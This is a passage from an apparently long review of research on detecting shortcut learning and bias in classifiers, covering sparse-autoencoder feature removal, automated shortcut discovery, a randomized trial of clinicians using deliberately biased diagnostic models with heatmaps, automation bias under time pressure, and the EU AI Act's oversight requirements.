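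A planted flaw can be a gap in the training data rather than a mark on the image. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained face-recognition models on data in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people compared heatmaps from a fair model and a biased one over 32 trials. When the bias concerned dark-skinned faces, they favored the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When it concerned light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time. The side views were missing from the dataset as a whole, so no single picture contained an object that a heatmap could mark.

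Researchers have also confirmed flaws that nobody planted. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a test in which adding an unrelated object or activity to a picture made an ImageNet-trained classifier less likely to recognize what was there and more likely to name something absent. Kim and colleagues used a concept test to find an unplanted flaw in a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often graded mild cases as moderate. Its score for "mild" was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade, and the doctor they consulted said she would want the model to give it less weight. She could recognize the problem because the aneurysm was already on her list of signs to check.

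## Text classifiers and machine-proposed shortcuts that people judge

A concept test covers only the features that someone has thought to name. In some newer methods, software lists the features a classifier may be using, and a person decides which are legitimate evidence. The person still has to recognize the illegitimate ones but doesn't have to guess them in advance.

### An occupation classifier that went by gender

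In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this on a classifier that sorts short professional biographies into professors and nurses. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was a weighted sum of the internal outputs of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. It named the right profession 61.9% of the time and the profession that matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it mislabeled about three quarters of the male nurses and female professors by choosing the profession that matched their gender.

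### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

The researchers wanted to remove gender from the classifier without removing profession. Switching off individual neurons would not do this, because one neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. They used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a layer's output down into a much larger number of features, in this case 64 for every number in the output. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the layer's output, and an activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present in a given text:

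layer output ≈ constant + sum over features of (activation × direction)

Training minimizes the error in this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activation. The penalty keeps most activations at zero, so only a few features represent each piece of text, and each of many features ends up responding to one recognizable thing. The autoencoder learns from ordinary text without labels, so nobody has to specify gender in advance.

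Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. A feature for female pronouns has the direction (1, 0), and a feature for nursing has the direction (0.8, 0.6). A biography activates them at 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, 0.6). If the "nurse" score is the sum of the two numbers, it is 3.4. Switching off the pronoun feature lowers the score to 1.4, which is the nursing feature's full contribution. Setting the first number to zero instead would lower it to 0.6, because that number also includes part of the nursing feature.

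In Pythia-70M, the reconstruction missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in a layer's output, and a person can't inspect or switch off a signal that lies in the missing part.

### Choosing which features to switch off

The autoencoders contained far more features than anyone could read. Marks and colleagues therefore ranked them by their effect on the classifier, meaning how much its loss on the training biographies would change if the feature's activation were zero. Measuring every effect separately would have taken too long, so they estimated it:

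estimated effect ≈ (change in loss per unit of activation) × (0 − activation)

For example, if a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation lowers the loss by 0.2, switching the feature off should raise the loss by about 0.6. That effect per unit can change as the activation falls, so they measured it at ten points between full activation and zero.

Sixty-seven features passed the threshold. For each one, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when it was turned off. One feature responded to nursing words such as "RN", and they kept it. Another responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it as irrelevant. They marked 55 of the 67 as irrelevant and set those features' activations to zero whenever the classifier ran. In an optional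 last step, they retrained the weighted sum on the same biased biographies, whose activations now carried much less information about gender.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
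| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The corrected classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data, although the correction used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. The human judgments also worked about as well as using the balanced data to choose which features to switch off. Profession accuracy was 88.5% both when the researchers followed the human judgments and when they switched off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data.

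However, this case was easy for the judges because they had built the biased data themselves and knew that gender was the flaw, and because many of the features responded to gendered pronouns or names. A feature that responded to words about childbirth would be harder to judge if one of the professions were midwifery.

### Repeating the test on larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the occupation test on larger language models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, and switching features off worked less well. It raised profession accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.8% with Gemma-2-2B, and from 70.8% to 77.1% with Gemma-2-9B. Retraining afterwards, which had been optional for Pythia-70M, was needed to bring accuracy to 94.2% and 96.0%, about the same as training on balanced data.

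A simpler method reached 90.1% and 94.7% without anyone inspecting features. It compares each biography with a set of concepts and classifies it using only those comparisons. In the version Marks and colleagues had tried, the concepts were 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "dissertation". Someone has to choose the right concepts in advance, which is easy when telling nurses from professors but may be much harder when classifying X-rays.

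Biased training data doesn't always produce the expected flaw. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Gemma-2-2B to train a classifier on male professors and female nurses. Profession and gender predicted the training labels equally well, but on balanced data the classifier's answers matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64% of the time. How closely they matched each one varied with training settings, such as the number of examples in each training step.

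They also replaced the human judge with a language model. After they adjusted its instructions using 60 hand-labeled examples, its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The language model tended to miss features related to a concept, so it would be a risky substitute for a person.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, automates the removal of features and measures how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

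score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

By this formula, the original result on Pythia-70M was (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured much lower scores for a standard Gemma-2-2B autoencoder on tasks using biographies and product reviews. The score was 0.17 with 10 features removed and 0.35 with 500. As autoencoders trained for longer, the score also fell in every case when the test removed 500 features and in two of four cases when it removed 10. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use this score to compare autoencoders.

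Software chose the features in these tests, so the low scores don't measure how well people judge. They are still a reason not to assume that the success with professors and nurses will carry over to other tasks.

### Patterns written as true-or-false tests

Autoencoders require access to the inside of a model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a method that looks for shortcuts in the text itself. They tried it on classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). It works as follows:

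1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but shouldn't matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. Software removes duplicates. A second language model compares each test's results with its description, and the first rewrites tests that don't match.
3. Software runs the tests on the training examples and keeps patterns that are associated with a particular answer in two separate parts of the data.
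4. For examples where the pattern is present but its usual answer is wrong, software checks whether the classifier gives that answer more often than it does without the pattern.
5. A language model rewrites examples so that the test changes from true to false but the right answer stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated answer falls reliably, UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

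The language model proposed 625 patterns. The software reduced these to 172 distinct ones, then selected the 10 with the best combination of association, coverage and precision. The last step, a counterfactual test, confirmed nine of the ten for BERT, an older language model, and six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained more extensively. The table shows five of the ten. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of the associated answer are three times as high when the pattern is present.

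| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 points | BERT |
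| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. That is true in general, but this example supports it only weakly. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by more than removing the one above it, and the pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect. The pattern may also be partly legitimate, since "all the shops were open" contradicts "none of the shops were open".

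UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two collections of film reviews. All were words that express an opinion, such as "awful" or "superb". It could test 13 of the 20 and confirmed none. The rewritten reviews had to keep the same opinion, so the classifier could still detect that opinion from other words.

UNMASK runs without human judgment, so a person should read the patterns it confirms before correcting for them. For a classifier that detects toxic comments, it confirmed ten patterns, which take only a few minutes to read. Six were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which are not evidence that a comment is toxic. But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". A developer who corrected for all ten would train the classifier to ignore some of the best evidence of toxicity.

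Correcting for the confirmed patterns helped in some tests. Retraining BERT's final layer on groups balanced by these patterns raised its lowest accuracy on any combination of identity group and label from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using hand-labeled groups. With a different retraining method, however, the corrected classifier missed more toxic comments about each of the eight identity groups than one corrected using a plain list of insults.

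### What the list can leave out

UNMASK can only find patterns that a line of code can express. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this excludes shortcuts based on topic or writing style. Even some simple patterns were missing from the final list for toxic comments, which covered six of the eight identity groups in the data but not "male" or "female". A list without those two groups would not have revealed the flaw in the occupation classifier.

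A search that finds no shortcuts is hard to interpret. The researchers also searched for shortcuts in a collection of AI answers that people had ranked by quality. In one part of the collection, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. The researchers could not tell whether that part was free of shortcuts or contained ones that the code couldn't express.

A vague description can hide a shortcut that the software has found. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognize five sounds. In the biased training data, each sound always came with a particular background sound, such as laughter behind applause.

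The software silences short segments of a recording to find the tenth of the recording that matters most to the classifier's answer. Six audio models then describe that tenth in words, and a language model condenses the descriptions from 30 recordings into five recurring concepts. A concept is kept if at least three of the six models support it. This serves the same purpose as clustering heatmaps, but the person receives words instead of a group of examples to interpret. Each accuracy figure below is the average of accuracy on the target sound and accuracy on all other sounds.

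| Target | Background in training | Accuracy with background | Accuracy without | Concepts listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
| Car | Male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird | Wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

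Four of the classifiers lost accuracy, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. The list named it specifically in three cases, but described wind only as "continuous sound". One of the six audio models had correctly produced "wind", but the rule requiring agreement removed it. An auditor could still play the recordings to find out what "continuous sound" meant.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the software never listed a background sound that a classifier had not learned to use. The lists did contain other odd items, such as "beep" and "explosion" for an applause classifier trained without laughter. The beep was probably music that the software had cut off abruptly, and the explosion was the applause itself. Either word could easily have led an auditor to suspect a shortcut, but the researchers did not test what people concluded from the lists.

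### Whether people can trust the descriptions

Descriptions can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. UNMASK named one pattern it confirmed for BERT after an "existential" first sentence, such as "there is a dog", followed by a negation. The code that tests for this pattern returns true whenever the first sentence contains "there", "is", "was" or "are" and the second contains "no" or "none", so most of the sentences it catches need not be existential. A language model had compared the test with its description and accepted it. A developer who reads the code can correct this mistake.

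Autoencoder features have no such code, so a person has to compare the description with examples of text that activate the feature. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a program for this, and three interpretability researchers used it on 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had described each feature. Each researcher assigned 138 to 168 labels by hand in about two hours, and the program extended these labels to the remaining features. By this estimate, 45% to 51% of the features had accurate descriptions. Most of the others activated on text with no discernible pattern, so a better description would not have helped.

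The features that matter most to a classifier may be easier to interpret than average. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable features were from 0 to 100. The mean was 81.5 for the features with the largest effects in the occupation task and 52.8 for random ones. A typical mistake was to describe a feature by topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammar ("plural nouns").

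An accurate description of a single feature can also mislead someone who wants to remove a concept. One expert in the DECODE study found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. If an autoencoder split gender similarly and a person switched off only one of the features, the classifier could still use the other.

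The three experts agreed only moderately to substantially, with kappa values from 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained. One also tended to read the descriptions before the examples. For one feature, this expert rejected a description containing the word "missing" because few examples contained that word. The examples did contain phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea, and the expert later reversed the decision. This happened with three features. The other two experts formed their own idea from the examples first and didn't have this problem, so Kim and colleagues recommend starting with the examples.

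They also compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers labeled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, each expert's full set of labels scored between 0.37 and 0.41, and the three sets combined scored 0.62. Most of the improvement came from having more labels assigned by hand. Each expert's hand-assigned labels alone scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the program's extended labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. A developer with a list of 67 features should therefore have someone read all of them. These experts took 45 to 56 seconds to judge each feature's description, so this would take about an hour.

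## Clinicians shown a biased diagnostic model with explanations

A hospital doctor sees a model's predictions one patient at a time, and some regulators hope that an explanation beside each prediction will help the doctor catch a biased model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations do help in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study published in JAMA.

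The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The study gave them nine short case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each of three diseases was to have caused the respiratory failure: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient could have more than one of these diseases.

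### How the researchers built the bias

The first two vignettes came without a model, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. In the next six, a model scored each disease from 0 to 100. Its scores were standard in three of those vignettes and biased for one disease in the other three. In the last vignette, an imaginary colleague gave advice instead. The researchers randomly chose which disease the bias affected, and randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

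The trial's registry record, reproduced on the website Syfrah, describes three biases. The model gave a high score for:

- pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over
- heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity
- COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

The scores for the other two diseases remained standard, and nobody told the clinicians which kind of model they were seeing. Whenever a score was above 50, clinicians in the explanation group also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap on the X-ray.

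The heatmap for the biased pneumonia score came from a model trained to predict age and highlighted bones outside the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For heart failure, the heatmap highlighted body fat, co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

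### What happened to accuracy

Without a model, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgments (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how the models changed this accuracy.

| Model's advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scores | 75.9% | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard scores with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
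| Biased scores | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased scores with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Clinicians who saw heatmaps with the biased scores were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the scores alone. This difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased scores or made the loss slightly worse. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would still have been about 4 points less accurate than with no model.

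The biased model may have lowered clinicians' accuracy on the affected disease by more than the table shows. The registered accuracy measure counts all three diseases equally, but the model was biased for only one. If clinicians did as well as before on the other two, their accuracy on that one fell by about 34 points.

A hospital could easily miss this harm because its clinicians' average accuracy can rise while one group of patients receives worse diagnoses than before. Suppose the bias affects one patient in ten and the effects in the table hold in practice. With heatmaps, average accuracy would rise by about 3 points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1). On these figures, it would not fall below the baseline until the bias affected about a third of patients.

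### Why the heatmaps did not help

The clinicians' errors suggest that they followed the biased scores. The Hospitalist reports that most of the lost accuracy was a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. People who trust a model that gives too many high scores would make this kind of error. If the model had only distracted the clinicians, they would probably have missed more real disease as well.

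One possible reason is that the clinicians did not know such a bias could exist. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. That fits the results but doesn't show that lack of awareness caused them. Comparing the clinicians who knew with those who didn't would give better evidence. Knowing about demographic bias would also have helped little with the COPD model, whose flaw was a filter on the image. In the experiment with planted flaws in dog-breed classifiers, people who had been warned still didn't clearly reject the flawed models when they saw heatmaps.

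The clinicians may instead have taken any explanation as a sign that the model was competent. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on heatmaps, reports that people tend to infer that a model is right when its heatmap highlights informative areas. In one study it covers, heatmaps led medical experts to find disease in normal images. But if this had been the main problem here, clinicians with heatmaps should have followed the biased scores more than those without. The clinicians with heatmaps were slightly more accurate, so the data give this account little support, although the interval does not rule out a small effect of this kind.

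The clinicians more likely misread the heatmaps or paid them little attention. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating. The participants were not radiologists, and a heatmap shows only which parts of the image influenced the model's output. Someone who sees highlighted ribs has to realize that the model may be estimating the patient's age, and then that it may be giving age far too much weight. The accuracy figures don't show which clinicians misunderstood the heatmaps and which ignored them.

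Even a clinician who understood the heatmap might have accepted it. Old age makes pneumonia more likely and obesity raises the risk of heart failure, so a heatmap that highlights bones or body fat is more plausible than one that highlights a copyright tag on a horse photograph. The model's fault was that it gave every old or obese patient a high score, whatever the other evidence showed. A single heatmap could not reveal this. A clinician would have had to compare several patients over 80, including some without pneumonia, but each clinician saw only three vignettes with a biased model.

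The study was also an online survey of clinicians who were younger than average, with a median age of 34. Doctors on a ward can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but they have less time for each decision.

### Explanations in other medical studies

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but it was less clear whether they improved decisions. Some studies found that showing similar examples or named concepts improved both opinions and decisions.

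Much of this evidence is weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and they treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. They also excluded 90 papers, after reading them in full, because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

Some explanations improve decisions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that recommends insulin doses. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with the system's help, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident.

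But the way the team produced these explanations could hide bad training data. Their software estimates how much each feature, and each pair of features, contributed to the recommended dose. After three experts reviewed the results, the engineers added rules that pushed the explanations toward accepted medical knowledge without changing the dosing model itself. One set of rules covered missing entries in patients' records. A model can learn to use a missing entry as a shortcut, for example because doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well. If this model did, a rule that removed missing entries from the explanation would make it look more sensible without correcting it. A developer looking for flaws should therefore keep the original explanations.

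*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested written and visual explanations in a clinical setting where both the predictions and the explanations could be wrong, as they can be in practice. Explanations improved participants' performance when correct predictions came with sound explanations and wrong predictions came with faulty ones. The biased models in the JAMA study met this condition, since their heatmaps highlighted the wrong parts of the body when their predictions were wrong. Clinicians still did badly, and a faulty heatmap can warn them only if they recognize that it is faulty.

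### Explanations in words

Written explanations may be easier to check than heatmaps because a doctor can compare each step of an argument with the patient's record. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old language model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

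The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the same answer as GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. For the list, the column counts only the top diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group, in points (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
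| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw little more than the diagnosis. The reasoning may instead have persuaded them to accept more of the right answers, and GPT-4 also gave more right answers in that format.

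Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate these effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it no longer had a significant advantage when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, compared with 77.6% in the control group. This smaller comparison may miss a real benefit because it leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer.

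The figures for wrong advice come from very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong about four of the 20 patients when it gave step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it gave the list. The trial also did not deliberately introduce a cause for the errors, so it measured whether radiologists could reject a wrong answer, not whether they could tell that a model had learned from bad data.

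In an experiment with non-experts, written explanations made people accept more wrong predictions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half judged from a few facts whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

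The explanations led people to follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy did not change significantly, which can happen when the gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A person accepts 56 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the 30 wrong ones, for a score of 68. If an explanation persuades the person to accept three more right answers and three more wrong ones, the person agrees with the model more often but still scores 68 (59 + 9).

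The participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they had a better chance of noticing the model's errors than a doctor who may never find out whether a diagnosis was right. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones. However, the participants were laypeople judging unfamiliar cases, and radiologists have far more knowledge with which to test an argument.

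### Training reviewers and withholding predictions

If explanations aren't enough, practice at finding a system's faults might teach people when to distrust it. In *To Err Is AI!*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bharos (2022) tested this with 234 people who used an AI system to identify fake reviews. The system highlighted words in different colors to explain its advice. During the training, participants changed colors they thought were wrong and received feedback on their changes. The training was meant to show them that both the advice and the explanations could be unreliable.

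After the training, participants relied on the system less, but they were no better at accepting its advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Bharos suggests that seeing the system's weaknesses early may have discouraged people from relying on it. If clinicians reacted the same way, they would avoid some of the harm from a biased model but also lose some of the benefit of a sound one.

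The participants' confidence in their own answers also depended on what the system advised. A reviewer can't treat confidence as an independent check if the advice has already influenced it.

Another safeguard is for the system to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test of this approach on 259 clinicians, in a set-up like the one in the JAMA study. Withholding these predictions reduced the overall harm from wrong predictions, but clinicians missed more cases of disease. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

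Withholding predictions also depends on knowing which ones are doubtful. The biased pneumonia model gave every patient over 80 a high score, so a rule that withheld only middling scores would not have withheld these errors. To catch them, the developers would have had to test the model on older patients without pneumonia, and they could then have corrected the model itself.

### What European law asks of data and reviewers

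Regulators nonetheless give human reviewers an important role. When the JAMA study appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration was already asking developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and legally requires data quality, transparency and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk.

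Article 10 requires developers to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is for and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

Article 13 requires developers to make the system transparent enough that the organizations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, how well it works for specific groups of people. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but the article does not require heatmaps or any other particular kind of explanation.

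Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the risk of relying on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

None of these three duties applies yet. High-risk systems were originally due to start complying in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on their type, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products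 covered by Annex I. Those products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so the later date would apply to much diagnostic software. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some requirements for certain products where other EU law already provides equal protection.

The clinicians in the JAMA study already had much of what Article 14 describes. They saw the model's output, with an explanation in half the cases, and could reject its advice. They still became less accurate when the model was biased. A system could therefore give reviewers these forms of oversight and they could still miss its errors. The missing standards could call for developers to test reviewers on cases where the model is wrong.

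Articles 10 and 13 put more of the checking on developers, who could have caught the biased pneumonia model easily. A developer who calculated error rates separately for patients over 80 would have found that the model gave all of them a high pneumonia score, including those without the disease. If the developer released the model anyway, the instructions could tell doctors to ignore its pneumonia scores for that age group, which doctors could do without interpreting a heatmap. The COPD model would be harder to catch, because a developer would compare filtered and unfiltered X-rays only if they already suspected the filter.

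The amendment extends to hospitals and other users of high-risk systems an exceptional permission to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital could use this to check whether a model makes more errors on obese patients or on a particular ethnic group. The permission takes effect before the postponed duties do. The amendment also requires organizations only to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, where previously they had to ensure that staff knew enough. Two thirds of the clinicians in the JAMA study did not know about the kind of bias that training would need to cover.

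## Checking a model's advice against the clock

Clinicians in the JAMA study followed a biased model while answering an online survey, without the pressure of a hospital ward. Many operators have a queue of cases and a deadline. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested how a visible clock changes the way people use a model's advice.

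### Prescribing medicine for imaginary patients

Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, and the participant chose one of five medicines. For example, one alien had a migraine, thirst, bloating, vomiting and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and tranquilizers treated the combination of low blood pressure, migraine, thirst and bloating. Vitamins would also have worked, but they treated fewer of the symptoms. The best medicine scored 1 point, an inferior one that still worked scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

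An AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, an inferior one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%, so a person who always copied it would score 0.70 on average. It gave an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its reason. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant repeated. This measure covers more than wrong advice, because the inferior medicines, which made up half of these recommendations, would still have worked.

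Some participants saw the advice along with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. A mixed group got advice before answering, after answering or not at all, chosen at random for each puzzle. Another group never got advice.

To create time pressure, the researchers put two clocks on the screen. One counted down to the end of the shift. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, and then continued into negative numbers. People who answered before seeing the advice got another 20 seconds to reconsider. Going over the recommended time had no consequences.

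In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks showing in every other shift. People who saw the advice first repeated 51% of the bad recommendations without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. With clocks, the mixed group scored lower than the other two groups that got advice (0.65, compared with 0.72 and 0.75). But people who had worked a shift with clocks kept working faster after the clocks were gone, so the comparison between shifts was unreliable.

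The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either with clocks throughout or without any.

| Advice | Score, no clocks | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, clocks | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Before a first judgment | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first judgment | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
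| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without clocks, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly in score, speed or overreliance. With clocks, the people who saw the advice first were the fastest and relied on bad advice the most, but their scores were similar to the other two groups' scores.

At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and repeat about seven bad recommendations, while someone who judged first would treat about 22 and repeat about four. The faster person would earn more points, roughly 22 compared with 17. A manager who tracked only speed and accuracy would put the advice first. That makes sense if a mistake is no worse than a delay, but not if a single bad recommendation could kill someone.

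The participants were laypeople solving puzzles with all the necessary information on the screen and an explanation they could easily check. Even those under time pressure took at least 41 seconds per decision, which is longer than some reported reviews of military strikes. Time pressure also may not always increase reliance on advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied on advice less when they had less time to reconsider after seeing it. People who have already answered may keep their answer when they run out of time.

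### How much weight experts give to advice

Experts can also rely on advice more when they are hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with a model's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

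The usual measure of how far advice moves a person is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

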